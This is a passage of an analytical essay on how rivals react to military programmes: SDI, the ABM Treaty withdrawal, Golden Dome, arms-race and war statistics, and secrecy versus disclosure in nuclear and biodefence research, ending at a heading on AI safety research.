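Podvig rejects the claim that SDI helped end the Cold War. Moscow agreed to resume arms talks in November 1984, before its internal estimates took SDI into account, and it didn't change its main positions to get them. He also doesn't find that SDI strained the Soviet economy, since most of the response consisted of older projects or never got beyond paper. Soviet leaders gave little attention to the cost of military programmes until about 1988, after they had made the important decisions about SDI. Podvig thinks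 Gorbachev pressed Reagan on SDI because the Soviet defence industry refused to accept cuts while it continued, so a limit on the American programme would have helped him restrain his own.

Podvig also concludes that SDI encouraged the missile work it was meant to dissuade, because Soviet designers started work on missiles that could beat it. His evidence that SDI failed to dissuade is stronger than his evidence that it provoked much of a response. SDI helped the defence industry get its 1985 package approved, but the package contained little new spending, and the missile countermeasures stayed in reserve. For weapons built in the 1980s, the reaction coefficient was probably close to zero. It might have been much higher if the talks had failed, as Podvig warns.

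Trachtenberg and colleagues agree that the Soviet build-up began long before SDI, and note that Moscow started upgrading its own interceptors in 1980. But they believe SDI convinced Soviet leaders that they could not compete in missile defence, and so pushed them towards reform and eventually collapse. Their discussion of SDI cites no Soviet records for this. On Podvig's account, Moscow stopped copying SDI because it had found a far cheaper response, and because testing weapons in space would have undermined its position in the arms talks. That makes the decision less clearly a case of dissuasion than it first appears.

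Some Soviet officials also feared that SDI's weapons could attack targets on the ground. Westwick argues in *The strategic offense initiative?* (2008) that historians have neglected this fear. Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated in 1985 that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn down cities in minutes. Physicists who advised the State Department in 1986 thought such attacks were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. They concluded that American officials could credibly deny any offensive intent.

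Gorbachev had already rejected that kind of assurance. He wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that "any weapon system is evaluated by its capabilities", not by what its owner says about its purpose. Westwick finds that Moscow continued to link SDI to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989, two years after it is said to have stopped worrying about the programme.

### The American withdrawal from the treaty

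In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty and began to deploy interceptors against a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Critics predicted a new arms race. Trachtenberg and colleagues reply that Russia and the United States signed the Moscow Treaty that year and then made the largest reduction in deployed nuclear weapons in history.

When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Russia was struggling to replace its ageing Soviet missiles, so its arsenal would probably have shrunk anyway. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia responded by announcing that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Multiple warheads are among the cheapest ways to overwhelm a missile defence.

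In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons that he said would defeat American defences. The Sarmat missile could approach the United States from the south. Avangard was a gliding warhead, Burevestnik a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon a nuclear-armed torpedo that could cross an ocean. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, a War on the Rocks article by critics of the American shield, treats all four as a direct response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the interceptors that followed.

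Their design supports this view, since they are meant to go around or under a shield. But some of the work is older. The Soviet Union began developing a gliding warhead in 1987, as the table shows, and Russia presented the warhead's 2004 test as an answer to new American plans. Sarmat was also due to replace an old Soviet missile that Russia would eventually have had to retire. The withdrawal probably gave Russia a reason to revive or speed up such projects, and may have led it to start others.

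CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, a survey of Chinese and Russian reactions, reports that Putin privately promised countermeasures of this sort in 2000, before the withdrawal but when the United States was already considering a national shield. A researcher who counted warheads ten years later would have seen a smaller Russian arsenal and, because most of the new weapons were not yet public, might have concluded that the American shield had no effect.

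Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a 2000 study which found that China, by contrast, had begun modernising its nuclear forces over a decade earlier, probably not in direct response to American missile defence.

### Golden Dome

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, announced in September 2026 that it would have a narrower aim, giving priority to defence against attacks by rogue states and strikes on American leaders. The Arms Control Association reports that he expects to finish a first stage, built mostly from existing systems, by 2028. A second stage with newer technology, including beam weapons, is due by 2035.

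Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $1.2 trillion assumes a system that would carry out all of Trump's 2025 order. That system includes 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which make up about 70% of the cost of buying it, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race*. Guetlein says the budget office is pricing something he isn't building, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the office's analysts.

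Funding so far is much less than either figure. In July 2025 Congress gave missile defence an extra $24 billion, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in orbit. Trump asked for another $18 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 budget year, but in September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggested the money was unlikely to arrive. By then, twelve contractors had passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

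Chinese and Russian officials object to what the finished system might do. In a joint statement in May 2025, they accused the United States of wanting to strike first and then block a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". But the CSIS survey found that experts in both countries doubt the shield will work or that future presidents will pay for it. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Golden Dome must be taken very seriously, but also that Russian missiles could get through any defence.

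Changes in what China and Russia are building are harder to find. China tripled its nuclear arsenal after 2020, but most of that growth came before Trump's order. In 2021 it tested a system that can carry a warhead partway around the Earth in orbit and bring it down from an unexpected direction. Russia's most useful weapons against a shield are the ones Putin showed in 2018. In its case for Golden Dome, the think tank uses this history to argue that both countries will expand their forces with or without the shield.

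The CSIS survey predicts that both rivals will respond mainly by doing more of what they already do. If so, there will be no new programme to date the response from, and researchers will have to compare the pace of building with earlier forecasts. Before Golden Dome, for example, the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. An arsenal well above that would suggest provocation, provided that the forecast was sound and nothing else had changed.

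Three anonymous sources told Reuters that in October 2026 the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*. Nobody has said publicly whether it hit. If the report is right, China is testing the kind of weapon it criticises in Golden Dome.

The timing doesn't show that China was responding to the American plan. Shiyan-33 went into orbit in March 2026, 14 months after Trump's order. That is quick for a new military satellite with an interceptor on board, so China had probably begun the work before the order. It may still have sped up the project afterwards, or gone ahead with a test it would otherwise have put off.

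American officials found the test alarming. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, notes that they also see the technology as a threat to American satellites, because a weapon that can hit a missile may be able to hit a satellite. Critics of Golden Dome say the same about its interceptors.

Both governments' public statements are a poor guide to their programmes. Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space* reports that Mao Ning responded to the first accounts of the test by repeating that China opposes any arms race in space. Trump said the United States tests weapons in space too. In September his air force secretary, Troy Meink, had acknowledged for the first time that the country already had weapons in orbit.

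New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had a fixed end date, and Trump said he let it lapse because it didn't include China. Russia can now legally put more warheads on its existing missiles, which is probably its quickest way to prepare for a larger shield. If it does, it could be responding to Golden Dome, to an American increase in warheads, or to the end of the limits. Outsiders will find it harder to count the warheads because inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020.

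### Reacting to a shield that doesn't exist yet

The critics in War on the Rocks argue that rivals respond to what a defence might do in future as well as to what it can do now. The history mostly supports them. SDI never produced a working shield, and the interceptors that followed the 2002 withdrawal numbered only a few dozen, far too few to stop a full Russian attack. Golden Dome has no interceptors in orbit yet. Because missiles take so long to develop, a rival that waits for proof that a shield works may be unable to counter it for years.

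A rival can respond early to a missile shield by researching a countermeasure, then deploy it only if the shield works. Suppose a working shield would inflict a loss of 100 on a rival with no countermeasure. Researching one costs 5 now, and deploying it costs another 60. If the shield has a 20% chance of working, doing nothing has an expected cost of 20. Researching now and waiting to deploy has an expected cost of 17, which is the 5 for research plus 20% of 60. Deploying at once costs 65. The rival does best to research and wait, much as the Soviet Union did in 1987. If it thought the chance was below 12.5%, it would do best to ignore the shield.

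A rival's estimate of that chance depends on what the shield's owner reveals. Guetlein's narrower aim might reassure Beijing if China could see that the design matched that aim. But the Pentagon has kept the design secret even from Congress's budget analysts, and the first stage of a limited shield may look much like the first stage of a complete one.

The ABM Treaty also made it safer for the Soviet Union to wait. The United States would have had to leave the treaty before deploying a nationwide shield, which would have given Moscow some warning. China and Russia have no such warning now. Suppose a rival thinks the shield has a 70% chance of working. If the rival could count on enough warning, its best choice would still be to research and wait, with an expected loss of 47. If it couldn't, its best choice would be to deploy at once, with a loss of 65, because doing nothing would carry an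 expected loss of 70. China has more reason than Russia to worry about waiting too long, because its arsenal is much smaller and the same number of interceptors could stop a larger share of it.

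## Whether arms build-ups are followed by war

The naval race between Britain and Germany ended in war, while the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without fighting directly. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to look past such conflicting examples by counting many cases. Most ask how often a dispute becomes a war when both sides have been building up their arms, so their results are about whether rivals attack rather than how hard they compete.

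### Four counts

In 1979 Michael Wallace published a count of 99 serious disputes between major powers. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. If those figures were right, an arms race was a strong warning that a dispute would end in war.

Critics objected to how Wallace counted wars. He split each world war into pairs of opposing countries, and these pairs supplied most of his evidence. If two allies fight three other countries, this method produces six cases, which look like six separate confirmations. He even included the Soviet attack on Japan in August 1945, years into the Second World War.

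Critics also doubted Wallace's measure of an arms race. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates in military spending, so growth of 30% on one side and 3% on the other scored the same as 10% and 9%. Two countries could therefore count as being in an arms race even if one was hardly arming. Other researchers couldn't reproduce his scores, which he never published.

Paul Diehl counted the cases again in 1983 with stricter rules. He counted a build-up only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years before the dispute, and he merged many of the overlapping cases from the world wars. War followed 3 of the 13 disputes that came after a build-up and 9 of the 73 others. If build-ups made no difference, one would expect about two wars among the 13, so three is hardly surprising. But there are too few cases to rule out a link. With four times as many disputes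 and the same proportions, the difference would have been statistically significant.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every test, and leaving out the disputed world-war pairs made little difference. One test applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes. War followed 14 of the 53 disputes that came after a build-up and 17 of the other 204. A gap that large would appear by chance about three times in 10,000.

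Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had both classed as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years. Britain and Germany, for example, avoided fighting in a crisis over Morocco in 1911 but went to war three years later. A fair comparison would also have to count wars that broke out within five years of disputes that followed no arms race.

Newer data cover 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, including smaller powers. Strategic rivals are pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors, and a confrontation counts as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people. Of the 95 confrontations that came after a build-up by both sides, 20 (21%) became wars, compared with 180 (8%) of the other 2,229. The measure of build-ups is still provisional.

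| Count | War after both sides armed | War otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The last two counts give fairly similar results. War is about three times as likely after a mutual build-up, although roughly three quarters of the disputes that follow such a build-up end without war. Most wars also start without a mutual build-up, as 180 of the 200 wars in the newer data did.

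### Build-ups as a symptom

A build-up may precede a war without causing it. Ethiopia and Eritrea arguably began arming against each other in 1996 and went to war in 1998. Their arms may have made them more willing to fight, or they may have bought arms because they already expected war.

In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for research into whether arms races lead to war directly, lead to it indirectly, or merely share a cause with it. Simple two-by-two counts can't distinguish these possibilities.

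Suppose that 100 of 400 disputes are over territory, and that 30% of these become wars, compared with 5% of the other 300, whether or not there is an arms build-up. Countries take territory seriously, so a build-up comes before 50 of the territorial disputes but only 20 of the others. War then follows 16 of the 70 disputes with a build-up (23%) and 29 of the 330 without one (9%). These rates are close to the real figures, even though build-ups caused none of the wars in this example.

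### The disputes that never happened

All four counts include only cases that began with a dispute. They therefore leave out the cases where deterrence works best, in which a country's arms frighten a rival out of making a threat and no dispute occurs.

Studying only disputes can make arms build-ups appear to cause wars when they prevent them. Suppose that 100 pairs of countries don't arm, and 40 of them get into a dispute, of which four become wars. Another 100 pairs do arm, which deters all but the most determined challengers, so only ten get into a dispute, of which two become wars. Arming has halved the number of wars, but a researcher who looks only at disputes will find that war followed 20% of those with a build-up and 10% of those without, and may conclude that arming doubles the danger.

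The error can also hide an effect of arming. If arming raised the number of disputes from 40 to 60, and a tenth still became wars, there would be six wars instead of four, but the table would show 10% in both rows.

In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified periods between 1816 and 1993 when strategic rivals were arming in response to each other, whether or not a dispute followed. They could therefore test whether arms races prevent disputes as well as whether they make disputes more violent. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars.

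They also used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate steps, in case hostility between the two countries was causing both the arms race and the war. Again they found no sign that arms races deter. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that mutual build-ups are dangerous, since it answers the objection that successful deterrence cannot be observed. It is weaker evidence that the arms themselves cause the danger, because no model can fully account for what two governments privately expected of each other.

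A 2011 study by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found that arms races were linked to war mainly in the later stages of a rivalry. By then the two countries have usually been through several crises and have less reason to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

### One country's spending

An arms race involves two countries, but a government setting its own budget wants to know what follows if it spends more. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examines this question in 161 countries over 75 years. It counts any armed conflict that involved a government and killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. By that standard, the countries were in conflict 26% of the time.

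Countries that spend more on their armed forces fight more, but this relationship almost disappeared when Benmelech and Monteiro compared each country with itself at other times and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year. A 12% rise in spending, about the size of a typical yearly change, had no detectable effect on conflict in the short run. Ten years later, conflict was about 2% less likely, a fall of about half a percentage point from the average of 26%. A country that raised spending by 12% every year for ten years would roughly triple its budget and cut its risk of conflict by 8.3%, from 26% to about 24%.

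Benmelech and Monteiro think the true effect, if anything, favours deterrence more than their estimate does. Governments often spend more because they expect a war, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. But the bias could also run the other way. A government that is becoming more competent may be able to afford a larger army and also police its provinces better, and the policing may be what prevents rebellion. The economists calculate that such unmeasured factors would have to be at least 1.5 times as important as the measured ones to explain away the result, which they consider unlikely.

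The whole long-run effect of military spending comes from conflicts between governments and armed groups such as rebels. Spending had no discernible effect on conflicts between states, but countries are in such conflicts only 3% of the time, so a modest effect would be hard to see. Still, a finding about rebels is weak evidence of how Russia or China would respond to a missile shield.

Their reassuring short-run result also depends on including data from recent decades. When they used only data from before 1997, higher spending went with more conflict in the same year. Conflicts between states made up a larger share of all conflicts then, so the older data may be more relevant to rivalries between major powers.

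The results also differed by type of government. In the more democratic half of countries, a 12% rise in spending went with a 3.6% fall in the long-run chance of conflict. In the less democratic half, it went with a rise of 0.84%, which is close to no effect. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that democracies start fewer wars of aggression, so their build-ups are more likely to be defensive. Democracies may also differ in other ways, such as having richer allies or fewer grievances for rebels to exploit.

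They then looked at pairs of countries. Direct conflict between the two did not change significantly after their combined spending rose, but the data contained only 40 such conflicts. When they added indirect conflict, in which one country helps the other's enemies, an 11% rise in combined spending was associated with about 5% less conflict ten years later. A pair's average chance of conflict was only about 2% a year, so the fall is about a tenth of a percentage point. This estimate used only pairs that fought at least once, directly or indirectly, and the effect was not significant when they included every pair.

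Deterrence theory holds that countries attack less when war would do them more harm. Benmelech and Monteiro found that higher military spending makes war deadlier overall. When all the countries in a conflict together spent 12% more, yearly battle deaths were 1.8% higher, though a country that itself spent 12% more lost 3.4% fewer of its own people. Yet the chance of conflict barely changed. They suggest that conflicts tend to continue and that greater harm does little to stop them, since the best predictor of a conflict in any year is a conflict the year before.

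### Which deployments go with less conflict

Total budgets also don't show where a country puts its forces. American forces abroad are a useful test because rivals can see them and their locations have changed a great deal since 1945. In 2017 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American military, reported that interstate war was less likely where American troops were stationed nearby, but threats and shows of force were more likely. Large numbers of troops inside a country were associated with more serious clashes, though not with war.

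Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, refined this work for the US Army by separating types of forces, such as tanks from light infantry and fighters from bombers. The United States sends troops to dangerous places, which makes the troops look like the cause of the danger. To account for this, they left out forces already in combat, compared each year's disputes with the previous year's deployments, and adjusted for how likely the United States was to station forces in each country.

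Heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, had the clearest link with fewer serious disputes when they were based near the country they protected. Aircraft carriers had little or no such link. Nearby fighter aircraft were associated with fewer minor disputes but a greater number of serious disputes short of war. Light ground forces inside the protected country were associated with more disputes, both minor and serious, but not with more wars. That last result depends heavily on Japan.

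Frederick and colleagues suspect that mobility explains much of this pattern. An aircraft carrier can leave next week, while moving an armoured division out of Germany takes a long time and attracts attention. This fits the theory that signals are more convincing when they are expensive and hard to reverse. Alternatively, mobile forces may deter just as well, but their effects may be harder to measure because they rarely stay in one place for a whole year.

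Air defence units are the closest thing in the study to a missile shield. They were associated with fewer minor disputes, whether they were stationed inside the protected country or nearby, and the study found no clear sign that they provoked clashes. This modestly supports the idea that rivals tolerate plainly defensive weapons. But a national shield might threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent in a way that a few batteries guarding an ally's bases don't.

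The study also covers about two dozen crises in which the United States rushed in forces. Just over a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two thirds of all crises. None of the crises in which the United States sent ground forces escalated. In 1994, when Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait, Saddam Hussein's government seems to have taken American ground troops especially seriously because, unlike air strikes, they could overthrow it.

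There were too few of these crises to correct for how the United States chose them. It could usually send ground troops quickly only to places where it already had bases, and rivals may have been more cautious there anyway. The countries it helped were no more likely than others to get what they wanted from the crisis, so the deployments may have prevented fighting without winning concessions.

### What the counts miss about a rival's own arms

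Frederick and colleagues' data record whether a dispute occurred, but not whether a rival built up its forces. If a rival responded to American tanks next door by doubling its own tank force but threatened nobody, the case would count as a success, even though the American tanks had provoked the rival into arming as well as deterring it from attacking.

Studies of arms races have the opposite gap, because they count a build-up only if both sides arm. If one country's spending persuades its rival to give up competing, they group the pair with those in which neither side armed, so they can't measure dissuasion. Benmelech and Monteiro's figures for pairs can't measure it either, since a rise of 20 in combined spending could mean that each country added 10 or that one added 20 and the other nothing.

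The counts give a rough idea of how often rivals arm together. In the newer data, 95 of 2,324 confrontations, or 4%, came after a mutual build-up. Among the disputes in Sample's table, the share was 21%. Full-scale arms races seem unusual even between rivals, which is consistent with the small average reactions in studies of defence budgets.

But these measures detect rapid growth on both sides, not whether one country is responding to the other. A country could raise its budget by 5% a year purely because of its rival and fall below Diehl's 8% threshold. Two countries could also both exceed it without reacting to each other.

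## What rivals learn from open research and from secrecy

Some military advantages, unlike an interceptor, stop working once a rival learns about them, because they exploit a weakness the rival could fix, such as a flaw in its software. A state can't deter a rival with such an advantage while it stays secret, but revealing it invites a countermeasure. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) found that a state is more likely to reveal such an advantage when it could replace the advantage if lost, and when it doubts that the rival can counter it.

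A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance of war, a secret way of tracking submarines would be worth 100 units in that war, and a rival who learned of it would have a 50% chance of countering it in time. The average loss from revealing it is then 5 units. If the state has another method that is 80% as useful, the loss falls to 1. If the rival also has only a 10% chance of countering the first method in time, the loss falls to 0.2, and even a small political gain would justify revealing it.

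Submarine tracking is also their main Cold War case. Long describes it in a podcast interview, International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the United States could follow Soviet missile submarines, which gave it a unique form of warning of a major war. It expected the Soviet Union to counter its methods fairly easily if it learned of them, so it kept them secret until a spy ring led by John Walker revealed them. The Soviet Union then built missiles with a much longer range and kept its submarines close to home, where its own forces could protect them. The leak may not explain the whole change, as Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks the new missiles also let Moscow follow an old preference for defence.

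By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its tracking ability, and this time its admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They believed that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines whatever it knew about American tracking. A former American policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow a mountain "too high to climb", a deliberate policy of dissuasion. Long thinks it was fairly effective. The interview is evidence of what the Americans wanted, but it can't show what the Soviet Union would have spent on submarines without this policy.

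Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also describes the opposite use of disclosure, which is to provoke competitors into spending on countermeasures to something they only partly understand. A state that does this wants a positive reaction coefficient, as long as the rival wastes the money.

A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were a real threat, and allegedly fed it false information about the technology. As of 1988, the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Scientists can rarely hide their methods this way, because other scientists want to see the method before they believe the result. A rival that is convinced by a paper has usually learned something from it, whether the subject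 is uranium or AI training.

### Szilard's campaign

In 1935, years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought Szilard's nuclear chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he had in mind at the time.

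News of fission reached New York in January 1939. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, fission might provide a new source of power or a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

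Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable about withholding results. Weeks passed without a cable, and a letter from Fermi to Joliot didn't mention secrecy. In March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing and, after a long argument, had just agreed to hold its papers back. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if Columbia kept withholding its papers, Joliot would have to do the same, since otherwise Columbia would see his results without sharing its own.

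At the end of March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

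The French refused to join the pact. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement whose only known backers were two refugees. The team might also lose funding for its work on nuclear power if others published first. The team had also read a news report that wrongly suggested Americans had already announced the discovery.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

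It's less clear how long silence would have held Germany back. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and German physicists knew why neutrons mattered. But few laboratories could do the experiment, and Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were attempting it. Szilard's plan might have gained several months, though probably not years.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons. That made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually took Szilard's side, and the result was withheld. Later that year German physicists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication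 might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans would at least have learned that their measurement was wrong.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed towards plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he chaired, which withheld the sensitive ones. The government was not involved. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so that the physicists who wrote them would still get credit.

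### What the silence gave away

After the German invasion stopped Soviet nuclear research, the physicist Georgy Flyorov tried to get it restarted, but neither his colleagues nor officials were interested. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

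Flyorov's inference was reasonable but far from certain. Suppose he first put the chance of an American project at 10%, and thought such a project would stop nuclear papers from appearing 90% of the time. If the papers would otherwise stop only 2% of the time, their disappearance raises his estimate to 83%. But physicists at war may also leave nuclear research to work on radar. If that would stop the papers 40% of the time even without a project, his estimate rises only to 20%. The silence was informative because American physicists had published freely before, which gave Flyorov a change to notice.

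Nobody has shown that the letter changed Stalin's mind. According to the review, it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet scientists had also made such proposals before. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged military work on atomic energy 14 months earlier.

Spies had meanwhile obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee told its government that an atomic bomb was feasible. Moscow also had intelligence about a German project. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that people had assumed such a weapon was out of reach for the foreseeable future, and that the secret reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. In September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by April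 1943 on whether a bomb was possible.

Espionage probably mattered more than Flyorov's letter. The absence of fission papers from journals showed at most that someone was trying to build a bomb, whereas the Maud Report gave reasons for thinking one would work. But Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British had planted the information. The Soviet project remained slow and short of uranium until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to give it whatever it needed.

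Soviet scientists then knew for certain that a bomb could work. They also had the spy Klaus Fuchs's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of the project. They still checked everything in case Fuchs was wrong, and tested their first bomb in 1949.

The Soviet Union sped up its work on the hydrogen bomb because it knew what the Americans were doing, although what it knew of their design was mostly misleading. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that intelligence from the United States first interested Moscow in the weapon. President Truman's decision in 1950 to go ahead with an American hydrogen bomb, and the American tests that followed, made the Soviet effort more urgent. But the early American design that Fuchs passed on did not work, and Soviet scientists spent years on it in vain.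 The hydrogen bomb they tested in August 1953 was an original design.

Soviet secrecy didn't calm the Americans either. Holloway notes that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the 1953 test and assumed that the Soviets were working as fast as they could.

### The German bomb

The Allies had made the same assumption about Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped to draft, warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was conceivable. The letter mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Like the empty journals, the halt in sales was a visible sign of hidden work, and Germany did have a programme by the time war broke out.

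Early in 1942, the German army decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of nuclear research. That summer, the US Army took over the American effort as the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $2 billion. Germany had practically dropped out of the race, but its secrecy hid the programme's weakness as well as it would have hidden its strength. Even if Germany had announced in 1942 that it was giving up, the Allies would have been foolish to believe it.

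In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory soon afterwards because he no longer saw a reason for the work, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Until then, much of the project's urgency had come from fear of Germany. Work continued because of the war against Japan, the money already spent and, for some officials, the Soviet Union. A rival's reaction to a supposed programme may therefore outlast the belief that caused it.

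Germans had similar fears about the United States. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, later said the Nazi government took a new interest in his field because it was worried about an American bomb. Heisenberg had wanted more funding for nuclear physics, so he isn't a neutral witness.

### Biodefence and suspicion

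Biodefence is harder for outsiders to interpret than an atomic bomb, which is clearly a weapon. It is research to protect people from biological attack, and it involves studying the diseases an attacker might use. A foreign government that sees the laboratories can't easily tell whether their owner is preparing to survive an attack or to launch one.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so whether a project is legal can depend on its owner's intent. The treaty also has no inspection system. *Dual Use Deception* explains why countries find it hard to agree on inspections for such technologies. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also part of much other military or civilian work, a country that lets inspectors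 in may expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and limited American research to defence. The United States turned part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons centre, over to cancer research, but the army kept a defensive laboratory there. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had thought the renunciation was a fraud until he toured American sites in December 1991.

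The United States may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret American programme existed. If so, the deception may have undermined real restraint. But the Soviet programme also had supporters at home. Leading biologists wanted money and standing for a field that the charlatan Trofim Lysenko had wrecked under Stalin, and the armed forces wanted the weapons. By Alibek's account, his superiors still wanted evidence of an American weapons programme after his tour had found none, which suggests they were looking for an excuse more than acting out of fear. The Soviet case therefore does little to show that defensive research provokes a rival, but it is good evidence that a rival may not believe in restraint it can't check.

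The argument resumed in July 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, saying it would put national security and business secrets at risk. In September the *New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects, all of which officials said were defensive and legal. Weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and yearly spending on civilian biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.

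Critics of the American biodefence programme objected to research that explored what an attacker might do, especially in secret, but not to vaccines or hospital supplies. In *Biodefense Crossing the Line* (2004), Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel argued that other countries would see some of the planned work as weapons development, and that some of it might actually be weapons development. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Supporters replied that a government can't prepare for threats it doesn't understand, and that publishing everything it learned would help attackers. Both sides had a point, because secrecy makes defensive research look more threatening, but openness can give a rival the results.

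No public evidence shows that another country started a weapons programme because of the American expansion, but it has given rivals something to complain about. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which Washington said were for public health. Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it, and ten members abstained. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and had an obvious use for the accusation, so the accusation is weak evidence of what Russian officials feared.

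Governments have tried to reassure one another without revealing their research results. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly reports on certain laboratories starting in 1987, and in 1991 they extended the reports to national biodefence programmes. Many members don't submit them. The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while running a secret biological weapons programme, which shows that a government can easily submit reports and still hide such a programme.

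## Whether published AI safety research lets rivals go faster

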